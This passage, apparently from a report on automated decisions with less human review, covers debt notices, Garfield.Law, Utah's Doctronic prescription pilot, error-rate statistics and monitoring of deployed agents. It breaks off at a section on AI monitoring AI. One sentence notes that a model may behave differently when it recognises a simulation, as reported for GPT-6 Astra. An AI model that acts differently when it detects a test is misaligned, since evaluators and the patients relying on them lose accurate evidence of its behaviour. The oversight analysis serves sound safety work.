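The gap may exist because staff caught some errors or because they handled clearer cases, so it doesn't measure what share of errors they caught. Even with staff involved, almost half the findings were wrong, which suggests that the rules and the data were at fault as well as the lack of review. A person wrongly found to have committed fraud may still have owed money, since people can be overpaid through an honest mistake. Michigan agreed in 2022 to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit over the findings.

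### Copyright takedown requests

Private companies have sent far more automatic notices than governments have. Under US copyright law, a website that receives a takedown request usually removes the material promptly, because doing so protects it from being sued. The person who posted the material can object afterwards. Software can therefore search the web for possible copies, send the requests and get pages removed without the copyright owner's staff looking at them.

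*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) examined a random sample of 1,826 takedown requests from more than 108 million sent over six months. Nearly all were automated requests to Google's web search. In 4.2% of the sample, the material clearly didn't match the work the sender claimed to own. If that rate held for the whole set, about 4.5 million requests named the wrong material. The study also found that 28.4% of requests had features that raised questions about their validity, such as a possible right to quote the work.

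Many of the 28.4% of requests may have been justified, so the figure is not an error rate. The study also doesn't show how many pages were wrongly removed, because Google can refuse a request. Requests written by people were not clearly better. In a separate sample of requests to Google's image search, mostly from individuals and small businesses, the researchers questioned about 70%. More than half of those came from one person, but without her requests the share questioned was still over a third. A deployer should therefore compare automatic notices with those people currently send, without assuming that the human ones are correct.

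Objections were rare in both groups. Someone whose page is removed from search results may never learn why visitors stopped coming, and filing a formal objection means giving a name and address and accepting the risk of a lawsuit.

### Letters in a lawyer's name

In the US, a debt collector can't simply print a lawyer's name on an automatic letter. In *Clomon v. Jackson* (1993), a collection agency had sent a debtor computer-generated letters with a copy of a lawyer's signature. The lawyer had approved the standard wording and the general procedure, but had not looked at the debtor's file or decided that she should receive a letter. A federal appeals court held that the letters misled her, because a lawyer's signature implies that a lawyer has formed an opinion about the case.

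Courts now call this requirement meaningful attorney involvement. It comes from consumer debt collection law, so it doesn't cover every legal letter, and it doesn't prohibit automated ones. In *Greco v. Trauner, Cohen & Thomas* (2005), the same court accepted a law firm's letter that plainly stated that no lawyer had reviewed the person's account.

The cases distinguish approving a template from approving its use against a particular person, which a deployer might confuse. The lawyer in *Clomon* had approved only the template. A company that approves an agent's instructions and then lets it write to 10,000 people has done much the same. A disclaimer may satisfy the court, but it doesn't make the debt any more likely to be real, and some recipients will pay anyway because the letter came from a law firm.

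### Garfield.Law

Garfield.Law, an English debt-recovery firm authorised in 2025, uses a language model to write letters and court documents for debts of up to £10,000. The client uploads an invoice and any contract, and Garfield checks whether the claim is too old and whether the debtor company appears solvent. It then drafts a polite reminder for £2 or a formal letter before a claim for £7.50, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*. If the debtor still doesn't pay, Garfield can file a claim, apply for default judgment, respond to a defence and prepare trial documents. It sends court documents directly to the court's computer system.

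The Solicitors Regulation Authority's *SRA approves first AI-driven law firm* lists controls besides the client's approval of each step. Garfield can't propose case law, because language models sometimes invent court decisions. Named solicitors remain responsible for everything it produces, and the firm planned closer checks during its launch.

In the American Arbitration Association's *Garfield Law*, the founders described a further control, a fixed-rule program that controls what the language model can do. For example, ordinary code checks the £10,000 limit and the deadline for bringing a claim, so a persuasive but wrong answer from the model can't change them. The client also sees what the system has extracted from each document and can correct it.

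By June 2026, Garfield's clients had started more than 600 claims and recovered £500,000, by the firm's own count. That month the firm announced its first court win. A freelancer used Garfield to pursue £7,000 in unpaid fees and answer a counterclaim, and won at Wandsworth County Court, the Law Gazette reports. Slaughter and May adds that Garfield drafted four witness statements and prepared the trial bundle. A human barrister argued the case in a three-hour hearing. The court didn't publish its judgment, and one win is little evidence about the quality of the other claims, particularly since most small debts never reach a trial.

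### How far is Garfield really unreviewed?

Garfield launched with human review. The client approved each document, and the founder, Philip Young, told the Law Gazette that he was personally checking all outputs. Artificial Lawyer's *Is Garfield the ‘1st AI-Driven Law Firm’ A Big Deal?* (2025) found only Young under the firm's name on the regulator's list of solicitors and predicted that he would be very busy. But six hundred claims in just over a year is about 12 a week, which one solicitor could plausibly check even if each claim produced several documents.

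Young always intended this to change. He told Legal Futures that once he was confident in the results, he would check only a sample of documents, chosen by risk. The client's approval would then be the only review most documents receive before they go out.

Clients are well placed to check some facts, such as whether a customer has paid, but they want the money, and the debtor has no part in the approval. A builder who did poor work may sincerely believe that the customer owes the full £3,000, and approve a letter that doesn't mention the leaking roof. Garfield's website states that it doesn't advise on the merits of a case, according to The Global Legal Post's *Legal regulator approves first AI-driven law firm*. When sampling replaces full checks, a letter may go out without anyone who has no stake in the claim considering whether the money is due. Creditors who write their own letters have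 the same bias, but they can't produce as many letters as cheaply.

Approval may also become a formality as clients send more letters. In Litigating AI's *Introducing Garfield AI*, Young describes customers who enter every debt into Garfield once it has been overdue for a certain time. Xero's *Garfield* (2026), the product's page in an accounting software store, advertises bulk creation of claims from unpaid invoices. A client who selects 50 invoices might read all 50 letters or approve them as a batch. In August 2025 the founders were also planning automatic text messages and phone calls to debtors.

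Nobody has published how many corrections Young made or what share of debtors successfully disputed a letter. Those figures would show whether Garfield is ready for sample checks far better than the amount it has recovered, because people sometimes pay money they don't owe.

### Language-model agents that send documents alone

No law firm, debt collector or landlord seems to have received a published sanction in 2025 or 2026 for letting a language-model agent send or file documents without human review. In the known cases, people used AI and didn't check its work. According to Slaughter and May, the law firm Pinsent Masons misled the High Court in *Cork v Smith* (2026) by relying on search results from an AI system, and then reported itself to the regulator. In *Munir*, an immigration tribunal dealt with two cases in which lawyers had submitted incorrect citations, and warned that lawyers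 who fail to supervise AI properly are likely to be referred to their regulator.

In both cases a person could have reviewed the document, so the cases are evidence of weak review. They came to light because a court and an opposing lawyer read the documents. When a landlord's software agent sends a tenant a false demand for £150, no court or opposing lawyer reads it. The tenant may pay, argue or move out, and none of these leads to a published judgment. The lack of cases is therefore only weak evidence that such agents are rare, and no evidence that their letters are accurate.

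### Safeguards for notices

Robodebt's failures suggest what a deployer should build before letting software send notices. First, each demand should include the records and calculation behind it, in enough detail for a stranger to work out the same amount. Robodebt could not have met this requirement, because the department had no fortnightly earnings figures to attach. A recipient who sees "14–27 March: A$1,000" can point out that they had no job that fortnight, which is much harder with a single total.

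A delay between drafting and sending a notice allows time for new information to arrive. Just before sending, the software should check again whether the person has paid, replied, moved or disputed the debt. For Garfield's clients, a payment that arrived that morning may not yet appear in the accounts, so waiting a day or two would prevent some needless letters and cost the creditor almost nothing.

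Posting a letter doesn't prove that anyone received it, so the software should look for a reply, a signature on delivery or a recent login to the account. If it finds none, it should try another channel, such as a phone call, before any deadline starts. A careful deployer will set a stricter standard than the law does. English court rules often allow a creditor to send a claim to the debtor's last known address, so a notice can be legally valid even if the debtor never saw it.

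A recipient's failure to reply should never be enough to establish a debt, because it doesn't make weak evidence stronger. An agency that gets no reply can ask the employer for the missing figures, as Australian officers did before Robodebt. A private creditor is entitled to seek default judgment, but someone other than the creditor should first check the address and the evidence, and search for replies that went to another inbox. It makes sense to keep human approval at this stage because far fewer cases reach it than receive a first letter.

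Recipients also need to be able to reach someone with the authority to suspend the demand. The Royal Commission recommended that the agency offer contact online, by phone and in person, and that it stop recovering a debt while someone disputes it, unless the law expressly allows recovery to continue. It also wanted the agency to stop automatically removing warnings about vulnerable people from their files. Robodebt was meant to exclude some of these people or give them extra help, but the warnings often lapsed and the letters went out.

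The number of staff available to answer should limit how fast the software sends notices:

notices a week ≤ staff hours a week ÷ (share of recipients who make contact × hours per contact)

If 40% of recipients contact the agency and each needs half an hour of staff time, 20,000 notices a week require 4,000 hours, or about 114 people working 35 hours each. With ten people, the agency could send 1,750 notices a week. Robodebt's expected savings depended on avoiding this work, so its budget left out a cost that recipients then had to bear. An agency should include these salaries when calculating what automation will save. If the savings disappear, it would do better to send fewer notices and choose the cases more carefully.

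## Testing, and withdrawing human review in stages

An agency that starts with a small number of legal notices can find out how often they are wrong before it sends more. Developers of other unreviewed systems can similarly begin with tests in which mistakes have no real consequences, then withdraw human review in stages as evidence accumulates.

### Six stages of evidence

Suppose a company has built software that renews prescriptions. In a replay, the software decides thousands of past cases, and the company compares its decisions with what doctors did at the time. This is inexpensive and exposes crude faults within hours. But the doctors may have been wrong, and a stored file may include corrections that a live one would lack, such as changes a nurse made to the list of medicines after phoning the patient. Stored files also lack answers to questions that nobody asked the patient, which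 is a problem when testing a chatbot that chooses its own questions.

In a simulation, actors or other programs play the patients and answer the software's questions. The company can include rare and dangerous cases, disconnect the pharmacy database or have a patient lie to get a drug. It can also simulate a year of renewals in an afternoon to look for feedback loops. But a simulation contains only the problems its designers thought of, and a model may behave differently if it recognises the simulation, as the UK's AI Security Institute noted when it tested GPT-6 Astra.

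In the next stage, often called shadow mode, the software runs on live cases but its decisions aren't carried out. A doctor who hasn't seen them treats the patient as usual. This shows how often real records are incomplete and what kinds of patients turn up. Comparing the doctor's decisions with the software's is also a fairer test than asking a doctor to approve the software's answer, because the doctor can't simply defer to it. Shadow mode works less well for a chatbot, because the chatbot and the doctor have to question the patient in turn, and the first conversation may change what the patient says in the second.

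The software handles the whole case, and a person approves the result before the software acts on it. This review prevents harm only from the errors the reviewer notices. Missed errors are also left out of the error count, so the company needs to know what share of errors the reviewer catches.

Review after the action is the first stage at which the software's decisions take effect before a doctor checks them, so the company can learn how patients and pharmacists respond. Some wrong renewals will reach patients, and doctors have to review them while a correction still helps. If a doctor looks at renewals once a week, a patient may have taken seven tablets of the wrong drug before the review.

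Once the system has passed these stages, people check only a sample of its decisions. Sampling finds common faults but easily misses rare ones. If 1% of renewals are wrong, a random sample of 50 will contain no errors about 60% of the time.

### Repeated runs and rare cases

A language-model agent can give different answers to the same case, so one correct answer is weak evidence even about that case. Suppose an agent that adjusts doses is right in 90% of its runs. It might be right nine times out of ten on every case, or always right on 90% of cases and always wrong on the rest. Running each case ten times would show which. If errors are random and equally likely on every case, the agent will get all ten runs right on only about 35% of cases. If errors are concentrated in certain cases, the company can look for what those cases have in common and send similar ones to a doctor.

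Errors seem to cluster, since most sets of repeated runs in METR's tests either all succeeded or all failed. If every run of a case gives the same result, running 100 cases ten times each provides no more evidence than running each case once.

A company can test whether its software decides consistently without knowing the right decision. It can reword a patient's replies or change their order, and check that the decision stays the same. If the software renews a drug for someone who feels "a bit dizzy" but refers someone who feels "slightly light-headed" to a doctor, the company has found a problem. This test would miss software that is consistently wrong, as Robodebt was.

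Rare cases need their own test, because an ordinary sample will probably contain none. Suppose one patient in 2,000 has just left hospital with a changed prescription that the pharmacy database doesn't show yet. A random test of 250 patients has an 88% chance of missing this situation entirely. The company can instead build 200 such cases and run them all. If the software wrongly renews the old drug in 80 of them, its error rate for these patients is 40%. To see how much that matters overall, multiply by how common they are:

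contribution to the overall error rate = share of cases × error rate in those cases

In this case, the rate is 1/2,000 × 40%, or 0.02% of renewals. A rate that small would be hard to see in an average, but over 100,000 renewals, 20 patients would go back to a drug that a hospital had stopped or changed.

### How much a clean record proves

If the true error rate is q, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of q that would give a clean record only 5% of the time:

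(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The same rule gave the upper limit on severe lows in the Control-IQ trial.

| Cases, with no errors | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

After 250 cases without an error, the true error rate could be zero, but it could also be 1.2%, which would mean about 1,200 wrong decisions in the next 100,000. A single error in n cases raises the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate from about 3 ÷ n to about 4.7 ÷ n. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 would then take about 47,000 cases instead of 30,000.

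The rule depends on several assumptions, and real tests often break them:

- Reviewers notice every error. If they catch only a share c of errors, the bound becomes 3 ÷ (n × c). With a catch rate of 60%, 250 clean cases support a claim of 2%, not 1.2%.
- The cases are independent. If 250 renewals come from 50 patients with five drugs each, and a misunderstanding about a patient spoils all five, the test really has 50 cases and the bound is 6%.
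- Future cases resemble the tested ones. The first people to try a new service may be younger and healthier than those who come later.
- The company fixes the number of cases and the definition of an error in advance. Software that is wrong 1% of the time has an 8% chance of getting through 250 cases without an error, so a company that restarts the count after each failure will eventually get a clean run.
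- The system doesn't change during the test or afterwards.

A strict pass mark also fails good systems. If the company requires 1,250 cases without an error, software that is wrong once in 1,000 cases will pass only 29% of the time. One solution is to allow a few minor errors but no serious ones, provided that somebody writes down which errors count as serious before the test starts.

### What a model update does to old evidence

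Strictly speaking, the count of clean cases returns to zero when the model changes, because the 1,250 cases are evidence only about the version that handled them. New versions can be worse in some respects, as Tandem's insulin software and GPT-6 Astra were.

A deployer can recover some of the old evidence by replaying the stored cases on the new version. If the two versions make the same decision in 1,240 of 1,250 cases, doctors need to examine only the ten that differ. But the new version might have asked the patients different questions, which a replay can't show, so doctors should then review decisions before the system acts on them, for a shorter period than before. The deployer should repeat both steps when the instructions, tools or data sources change. The contract should fix the model version and require the supplier to give notice before replacing it, so that the deployer knows about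 the change.

### Utah's Doctronic pilot

Utah's prescription pilot with Doctronic is the best public example of a plan for withdrawing human review. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can suspend state rules for companies that test AI, sets out the terms in its *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Despite the word "draft", the parties signed the agreement in October 2025, and the service opened to patients around the end of that year.

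Doctronic's AI may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if the drug is on a list of about 190, which includes treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It may not start a new prescription, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. Patients can get only a limited number of renewals before they have to see a clinician. The checks happen in this order:

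1. The patient opens an account and proves their identity through an outside verification company.
2. The patient uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose, and matches the name to the patient.
3. The software looks up the patient in Surescripts, a US network that holds prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a doctor.
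4. The chatbot asks what the drug is for, whether it works and whether there are side effects. It also asks about other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and any blood tests the drug requires.
5. The software compares the answers with clinical guidelines and either approves the renewal or refers the case to a doctor.
6. During the first phase, a doctor licensed in Utah reviews the renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
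7. The pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI and can refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors.

Patients can ask for a human doctor at any point. The software can check the prescription against the photo and the Surescripts record. It can't check patients' answers to the chatbot's questions this way, so a patient who wrongly believes that a recent blood test was normal can pass.

Review then falls away in three phases:

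| Phase | Patients | What doctors review | Upper bound if they find no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | 1.2% |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards | 0.24% for both phases together |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month | Depends on the sample |

The agreement requires Doctronic to report benchmarks in each phase, such as the share of requests the AI approves and how often doctors agree with it, but sets no minimum for either. The office can end the agreement at any time, which gives it real power over the company, but a pass mark fixed in advance would make it harder for either side to explain away a poor result. A pass mark for approvals would be risky, though, because the company could meet it by approving more doubtful requests.

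The plan starts with human review before the AI acts and includes no replay, simulation or shadow period for prescription renewals. Doctronic instead cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, which both of its founders co-wrote. The AI's main diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Urgent care is a different task from renewing prescriptions because its patients arrive with a new complaint, while someone who has taken the same tablets for years may feel well as their kidneys get worse.

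The agreement also provides for regularly updating the software's safety settings and training the AI on clinical outcomes. Either could change the system during the test, but no clause restarts the count of patients if it does. Mello fears a similar problem after the pilot. Once people have accepted an AI tool, its maker may change it significantly with much less scrutiny, according to the summary of the argument in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

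### 250 patients, or 250 in each drug group?

Published accounts differ on when the first phase ends. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) gives a similar account. The signed agreement refers to "the first 250 patients processed through the system", and Mello reads it the same way. The agreement is binding, so the phase ends after 250 patients overall. The office's director can amend the plan in writing, which might explain the reported count for each class, but the published text contains no such count.

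The difference matters because the drug list has at least nine classes. Counting by class would require about 2,250 reviewed renewals before the last class reached the second phase, and if reviewers found no errors, the upper bound on the error rate would be 1.2% for each class. If 250 patients were instead spread evenly over nine classes, each class would have only about 28, and the bound for each would be about 11%. Error-free renewals of allergy tablets are weak evidence that the system handles blood thinners safely, so counting by class, as the press described, would be the better test.

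Whichever count applies, the pilot was apparently still in its first phase in December 2026. In April, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) confirmed that a doctor approved every renewal. The letter also made the second phase conditional on consistent safety in the first, so reaching 250 patients is not enough. A status update about three months after launch still put the pilot in the first phase. By October, according to Nonalgorithmic, the state was only beginning to review the company's figures, with the help of ten volunteer clinicians. The public record shows no move to the second phase after that. The agreement's first 12 months ended in October, but it allows one extension of up to a year. The state has presumably granted the extension, since Nonalgorithmic described the service as open in late November.

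### Results up to September 2026

The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained the results that Doctronic reported to the state, and the radio station KUER published them on 22 October. Nonalgorithmic summarises KUER's report. Between January and September, patients made 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600. The company claims 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. In 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, both reviewing doctors disagreed with the AI over a safety concern.

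If those 13 came from the fewer than 600 that the AI completed, they make up at least 2.2%. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing 13 or more in 600 cases would be less than 1%. A safety concern does not mean that a patient was injured, and in the first phase a doctor could stop the renewal. But if the concerns were justified, the AI working alone would have sent 13 prescriptions with safety problems to a pharmacy.

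The state's own data from the first five months, which TechTarget reports, are less flattering than the company's claim. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. They thought 69% of the referrals were appropriate and 31% too cautious. In every 100 cases, that makes:

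| The AI's decision | Cases | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | 72 | 65.5 | 6.5, wanting more information |
| Refer to a doctor | 28 | 19.3 | 8.7, finding the referral too cautious |

Doctors therefore agreed with about 85% of all the AI's decisions. The company's 97% may cover later months, or the company may have counted requests for more information as agreement. The 72% is also hard to reconcile with the AI completing barely a quarter of all requests. Perhaps many patients gave up or asked for a drug that wasn't on the list, and the state left them out of its count.

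The Utah Department of Commerce said after the first two monthly reports that it had heard of no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors as no more than a "minor-to-moderate" risk. An outside team that tried to manipulate the system found potential weaknesses, though the department judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The department had no robust evidence of benefit because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases.

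The pilot received about 257 requests a month in its first nine months. At that rate, collecting 30,000 cases would take almost ten years, even if the AI completed every request. Doctronic will change its model many times before then. The pilot therefore can't show by counting alone that serious errors are rarer than 1 in 10,000. The state would have to rely on keeping dangerous drugs off the list and on testing rare cases deliberately.

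### Why agreement with doctors doesn't measure harm

If 95 of every 100 prescription renewal requests are safe, software that approves all 100 would agree with a perfect doctor 95% of the time and catch none of the five dangerous ones. An agreement rate counts a needless referral the same as a missed fatal drug interaction, so 97% agreement could be excellent or terrible, depending on which kinds of disagreement make up the other 3%.

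The doctor and the AI can also make the same mistake. In Utah, the reviewing doctors judged renewals using the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new diagnosis, both would approve the drug and the case would count as agreement. The doctors may also defer to the AI's recommendation because they see it before making their own judgment. Nobody has published how often two doctors who judged these requests separately would agree, so there is no baseline for the AI's agreement rate.

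The claim of no adverse events is closer to what patients care about, but it is still weak evidence of safety. By the 3 ÷ n rule, 600 renewals without an event are compatible with a rate as high as 1 in 200. The agreement requires Doctronic to report only those harms "of which Participant becomes aware". Someone whose kidney function declines may see another doctor months later and never connect the decline with the renewal. Doctors also approved every renewal in this phase, so the record shows how the AI performed with a doctor's review.

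To measure harm, the state would have to follow patients after the renewal. It could record hospital visits, abnormal blood tests and drugs that a doctor later stopped. It could then compare patients who used the AI with similar patients who renewed through a clinic. It should also count missed doses, since the AI may prevent harm by helping people who would otherwise have run out of tablets. Random assignment would make the comparison much fairer, because people who choose a chatbot probably differ from those who see a doctor.

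### The dispute over what a renewal requires

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. They argued that a clinician must reassess the patient at every refill, because the dose may need adjusting and the patient may have new side effects or drug interactions. The American College of Physicians made a similar point in a joint letter to the board's chair, adding that a refill request can be a chance to notice that someone is getting worse. The chair, Alan Smith, told a board meeting that he feared nothing would happen "until we have some deaths", according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026).

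The state refused the next day. The directors of the AI office and the licensing division replied in the Utah Department of Commerce letter that several medical professionals had vetted the plan, that doctors reviewed every decision in the first phase, and that the AI had to refer complex cases. They invited the board to examine the results and comment on future pilots. That was a good answer for the first phase, but the board was objecting to a plan whose purpose is to stop the doctors' review. The first phase can only partly show whether software can do the reassessment alone.

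Researchers made the objection more precise in JAMA Internal Medicine in August. According to Nonalgorithmic, they found no evidence in the public materials that Doctronic's system can access laboratory results or doctors' notes. Levothyroxine (for an underactive thyroid) and sacubitril-valsartan (for heart failure), both on Doctronic's list, require blood tests for safe use. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," the researchers wrote. Robodebt, which used annual income totals, had the same weakness.

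The state had already considered this in May, in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The memorandum explains that Surescripts holds a record of what pharmacies have dispensed, while a full health record may also contain kidney tests, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses and a hospital's decision to stop a drug. The office weighed three options:

- Require access to the patient's health record, or else a free video appointment, before the AI can renew anything.
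- Recommend one or the other to each patient, and record the reasons of those who decline.
- Leave the pilot as it is.

It chose the second. A strict requirement would shut out many of the people the pilot is meant to help, since by one estimate 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. Existing practice isn't always better informed. Utah pharmacists can already give a 30-day emergency refill from the pharmacy's own records, telehealth doctors renew drugs for patients they have never met, and busy clinics approve requests from a queue with little individual review. The office also cited an estimate that 125,000 deaths a year among Americans are linked to not taking medicines as prescribed.

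The board compares the AI with a doctor who reassesses each patient, while the office compares it with how renewals are ordinarily handled. The office's comparison is more useful for deciding whether patients would be better off, but someone has to measure the quality of ordinary renewals rather than assume it is poor. The memorandum acknowledges that national data on how carefully doctors review renewals are limited, and that missing records matter most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic handles.

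Two of the office's supporting arguments are weaker. It assumed that doctors would review every renewal, but they do so only in the first phase. It also relied on the drug list to exclude medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the same memorandum proposes that patients have current laboratory results on file before the AI renews three drugs that prevent blood clots, and a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug. It also proposes removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, from the list. These proposals suggest a better rule than any of the three options. The AI could renew allergy tablets without a health record, but would have to refer requests for any drug that needs a blood test unless it could see a recent result. The state has dropped two drugs from the list since the board's protest, according to HealthDay's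 *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026).

### Nolla Health and August AI

In October 2026 Utah approved three more pilots. Two involve prescriptions, and the third, from Expect Fitness, uses AI to plan pelvic floor therapy. An earlier pilot with Legion Health was already under way, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026).

Nolla Health's app goes further than Doctronic's because it writes new prescriptions. It scans the patient's face, scores the acne, weighs the score against the patient's medical history and chooses a treatment. August AI renews existing prescriptions, as Doctronic does. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes August AI's checks, which compare each request with Surescripts data and look for interactions, gaps in treatment and signs that the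 patient is suicidal.

| | Doctronic | August AI | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI may do | Renew about 190 drugs | Renew long-term drugs for stable adults | Prescribe eight acne treatments that go on the skin |
| Review before sending | First 250 patients | Every renewal in the first phase | First 100 patients |
| Review after that | Every renewal for the next 1,000 patients, then 5–10% a month | After sending, once regulators agree in writing | Weekly for the next 400 patients, then at least 10% a month |

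If there were no errors, Nolla's first 100 patients would support an upper bound of 3% on the error rate, and all 500 would support one of 0.6%. Both bounds are weaker than Doctronic's, but that may be reasonable because the likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Weekly review is also more suitable for a cream that irritates the skin than for a blood thinner. The greater danger is probably that the app treats something that isn't acne, so a good test would include photographs of other skin conditions.

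The state seems to have learned from the Doctronic dispute. HealthDay reports that Nolla met the licensing board before its approval, and that a doctor chosen by the board oversees the reviews. August AI needs written permission to reduce human oversight, so reaching a set number of patients isn't enough to move it to the next phase. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) adds that the expanded programme includes outside evaluators, which Doctronic's original agreement didn't require.

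### The FDA's position

The FDA examined evidence for automated insulin pumps before they reached the market, but it has stayed out of the Utah pilots. In January 2026 it declined to comment on Doctronic and said the matter was outside its purview, according to Becker's Hospital Review. By July it had signalled that it didn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah can waive only its own rules, and the agreement leaves Doctronic subject to federal law.

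Some experts think Doctronic needs the FDA's permission because the agency is supposed to oversee AI that directly affects medical decisions. The company's executives regard their AI as part of the state-regulated practice of medicine and wouldn't tell The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) whether they had asked for the FDA's permission. The FDA could still change its position, which is a risk for any clinic that organizes its work around the service.

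For now, the main test of Doctronic's AI is the one Utah and the company agreed on. The founders have held talks with officials in Texas, Arizona and Missouri. Before relying on Utah's results, those states should ask which version of the software produced them and how many renewals went out without a doctor's approval.

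## Monitoring a running agent, stopping it and correcting its errors

If Utah's prescription pilot reaches its third phase, doctors will read only 5–10% of renewals, so Doctronic will have to find most faults another way. Ordinary software monitoring won't be enough, because it checks whether a program is running, how fast it responds and how often it reports an error. An agent that promptly renews the wrong drug passes all three checks. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) classes 53% of the public AI incidents it could verify as silent failures, which this kind of monitoring misses.

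### What to watch when nobody reads each decision

| Signal | When it arrives | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in the inputs, such as more blank fields | Before the agent acts | Wrong data that looks normal |
| Running totals against limits | Within seconds | Wrong decisions of ordinary size |
| Unusual steps, such as repeated failed attempts | During the task | Wrong decisions reached by the usual steps |
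| Disagreement with an independent check | Minutes to a day | Errors that share a cause with the check |
| Share of cases escalated | The same day | Cases that no escalation rule covers |
| Complaints and reversed decisions | Days to weeks | People who never got the letter, or gave up |
| Outcomes, such as hospital visits | Weeks to years | Harm that nobody connects with the decision |

Although the early signals can arrive in time to prevent harm, most show only that something has changed. Outcomes are better evidence of whether the decisions were right, but they come too late to prevent much harm. If the first successful appeal takes three weeks, an agency that sends 5,000 letters a day will have sent 105,000 by then. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, found that the correct answers needed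 to check a running system are often late, expensive or unavailable.

A rise or a fall in referrals can be a warning. If the agent usually refers 100 letters a day to an officer and one day refers 20, the cases may have become easier, or a field that the referral rule uses may have gone blank.

Small, lasting changes are harder to see than sudden ones. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) uses a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, an alarm that adds up small deviations from normal. It learns what is normal from successful runs, so it needs no examples of failure. An agency could apply the same method to daily complaints:

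new total = old total + today's complaints − allowance (or 0, if the result is negative)

Suppose the agency normally gets 10 complaints a day, sets the allowance at 12 and investigates when the running total of complaints above the allowance reaches 15. If complaints rise to 15 a day, the total grows by 3 a day and triggers an investigation on the fifth day. A daily limit of 15 complaints would work less well, because even at the normal rate, chance brings 15 or more on about one day in 12.

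Each threshold needs a named person responsible for it and a written plan for what to do when it is crossed. One participant in the NIST workshops complained that it was unclear what to do once monitoring had found an anomaly. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) also advises matching each user's complaint to the record of the agent's steps, so that investigators can see what happened.

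Somebody should also regularly read what the agent sends. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 silent failures in a personal assistant built on language models. They lasted between 13 hours and 60 days, and the system's 4,286 software tests kept passing during most of them. In one case, error messages got into the material the model was summarising, and the model wrote a confident report about a crisis at Hugging Face that hadn't happened. A person reading the assistant's output discovered about 70% of the failures. That share may be lower elsewhere, because Wu runs the system and classified the failures, and the study excluded faults that the tests had caught. Detecting the failures took roughly 10 to 100 times as long as repairing them.

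### How much a sample finds

Suppose a service renews 1,000 prescriptions a month and each renewal has a 0.5% chance of being wrong, so about five are wrong. The chance that a random sample of n renewals contains no error is 0.995ⁿ.

| What the reviewer reads | Chance of seeing no error |
|---|---|
| 50 random renewals in one month | 78% |
| 100 random renewals in one month | 61% |
| 100 a month, pooled over three months | 22% |
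| 100 a month, pooled over six months | 5% |
| 80 high-risk renewals and 20 others, if four of the five errors are high-risk | 4% |
| The same 100, if none of the errors are high-risk | 89% |

These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every error. A reviewer who recognises 60% of errors and reads 100 random renewals a month will find no errors in 74% of months.

Pooling the monthly samples makes an error more likely to appear, but about 30 wrong renewals will go out during the six months. Pooling can also hide a sudden fault. If the error rate jumps from 0.5% to 5% in the sixth month, the six-month average is only 1.25%, while that month's own sample will probably contain about five errors. The service should check each month's sample for new faults and use the pooled samples to estimate the usual rate.

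Sampling by risk finds errors faster if the service can identify which renewals are most likely to contain them. In the table, the service marks 100 of the 1,000 renewals as high-risk because, for example, a blood test is old or the dose has recently changed. If most errors are in that group, the reviewer will find at least one in 96% of months. But if all the errors are among the 900 ordinary renewals, the reviewer reads only 20 of those and is less likely to find an error than with a random sample.

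A sample chosen by risk also needs weighting before anyone quotes an error rate from it. Suppose the reviewer finds three errors among the 80 high-risk renewals and none among the other 20. That is 3% of the sample, but the estimate for all renewals is much lower:

10% × (3 ÷ 80) + 90% × (0 ÷ 20) = 0.375%

Even this estimate is shaky, because 20 ordinary renewals without an error are weak evidence about the other 880.

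### AI that monitors AI

A second AI can read every decision, which no human reviewer could afford to do. How useful its alerts are depends on the share of decisions that fail (f), the share of failures it detects (d) and the share of good decisions it flags by mistake (a):

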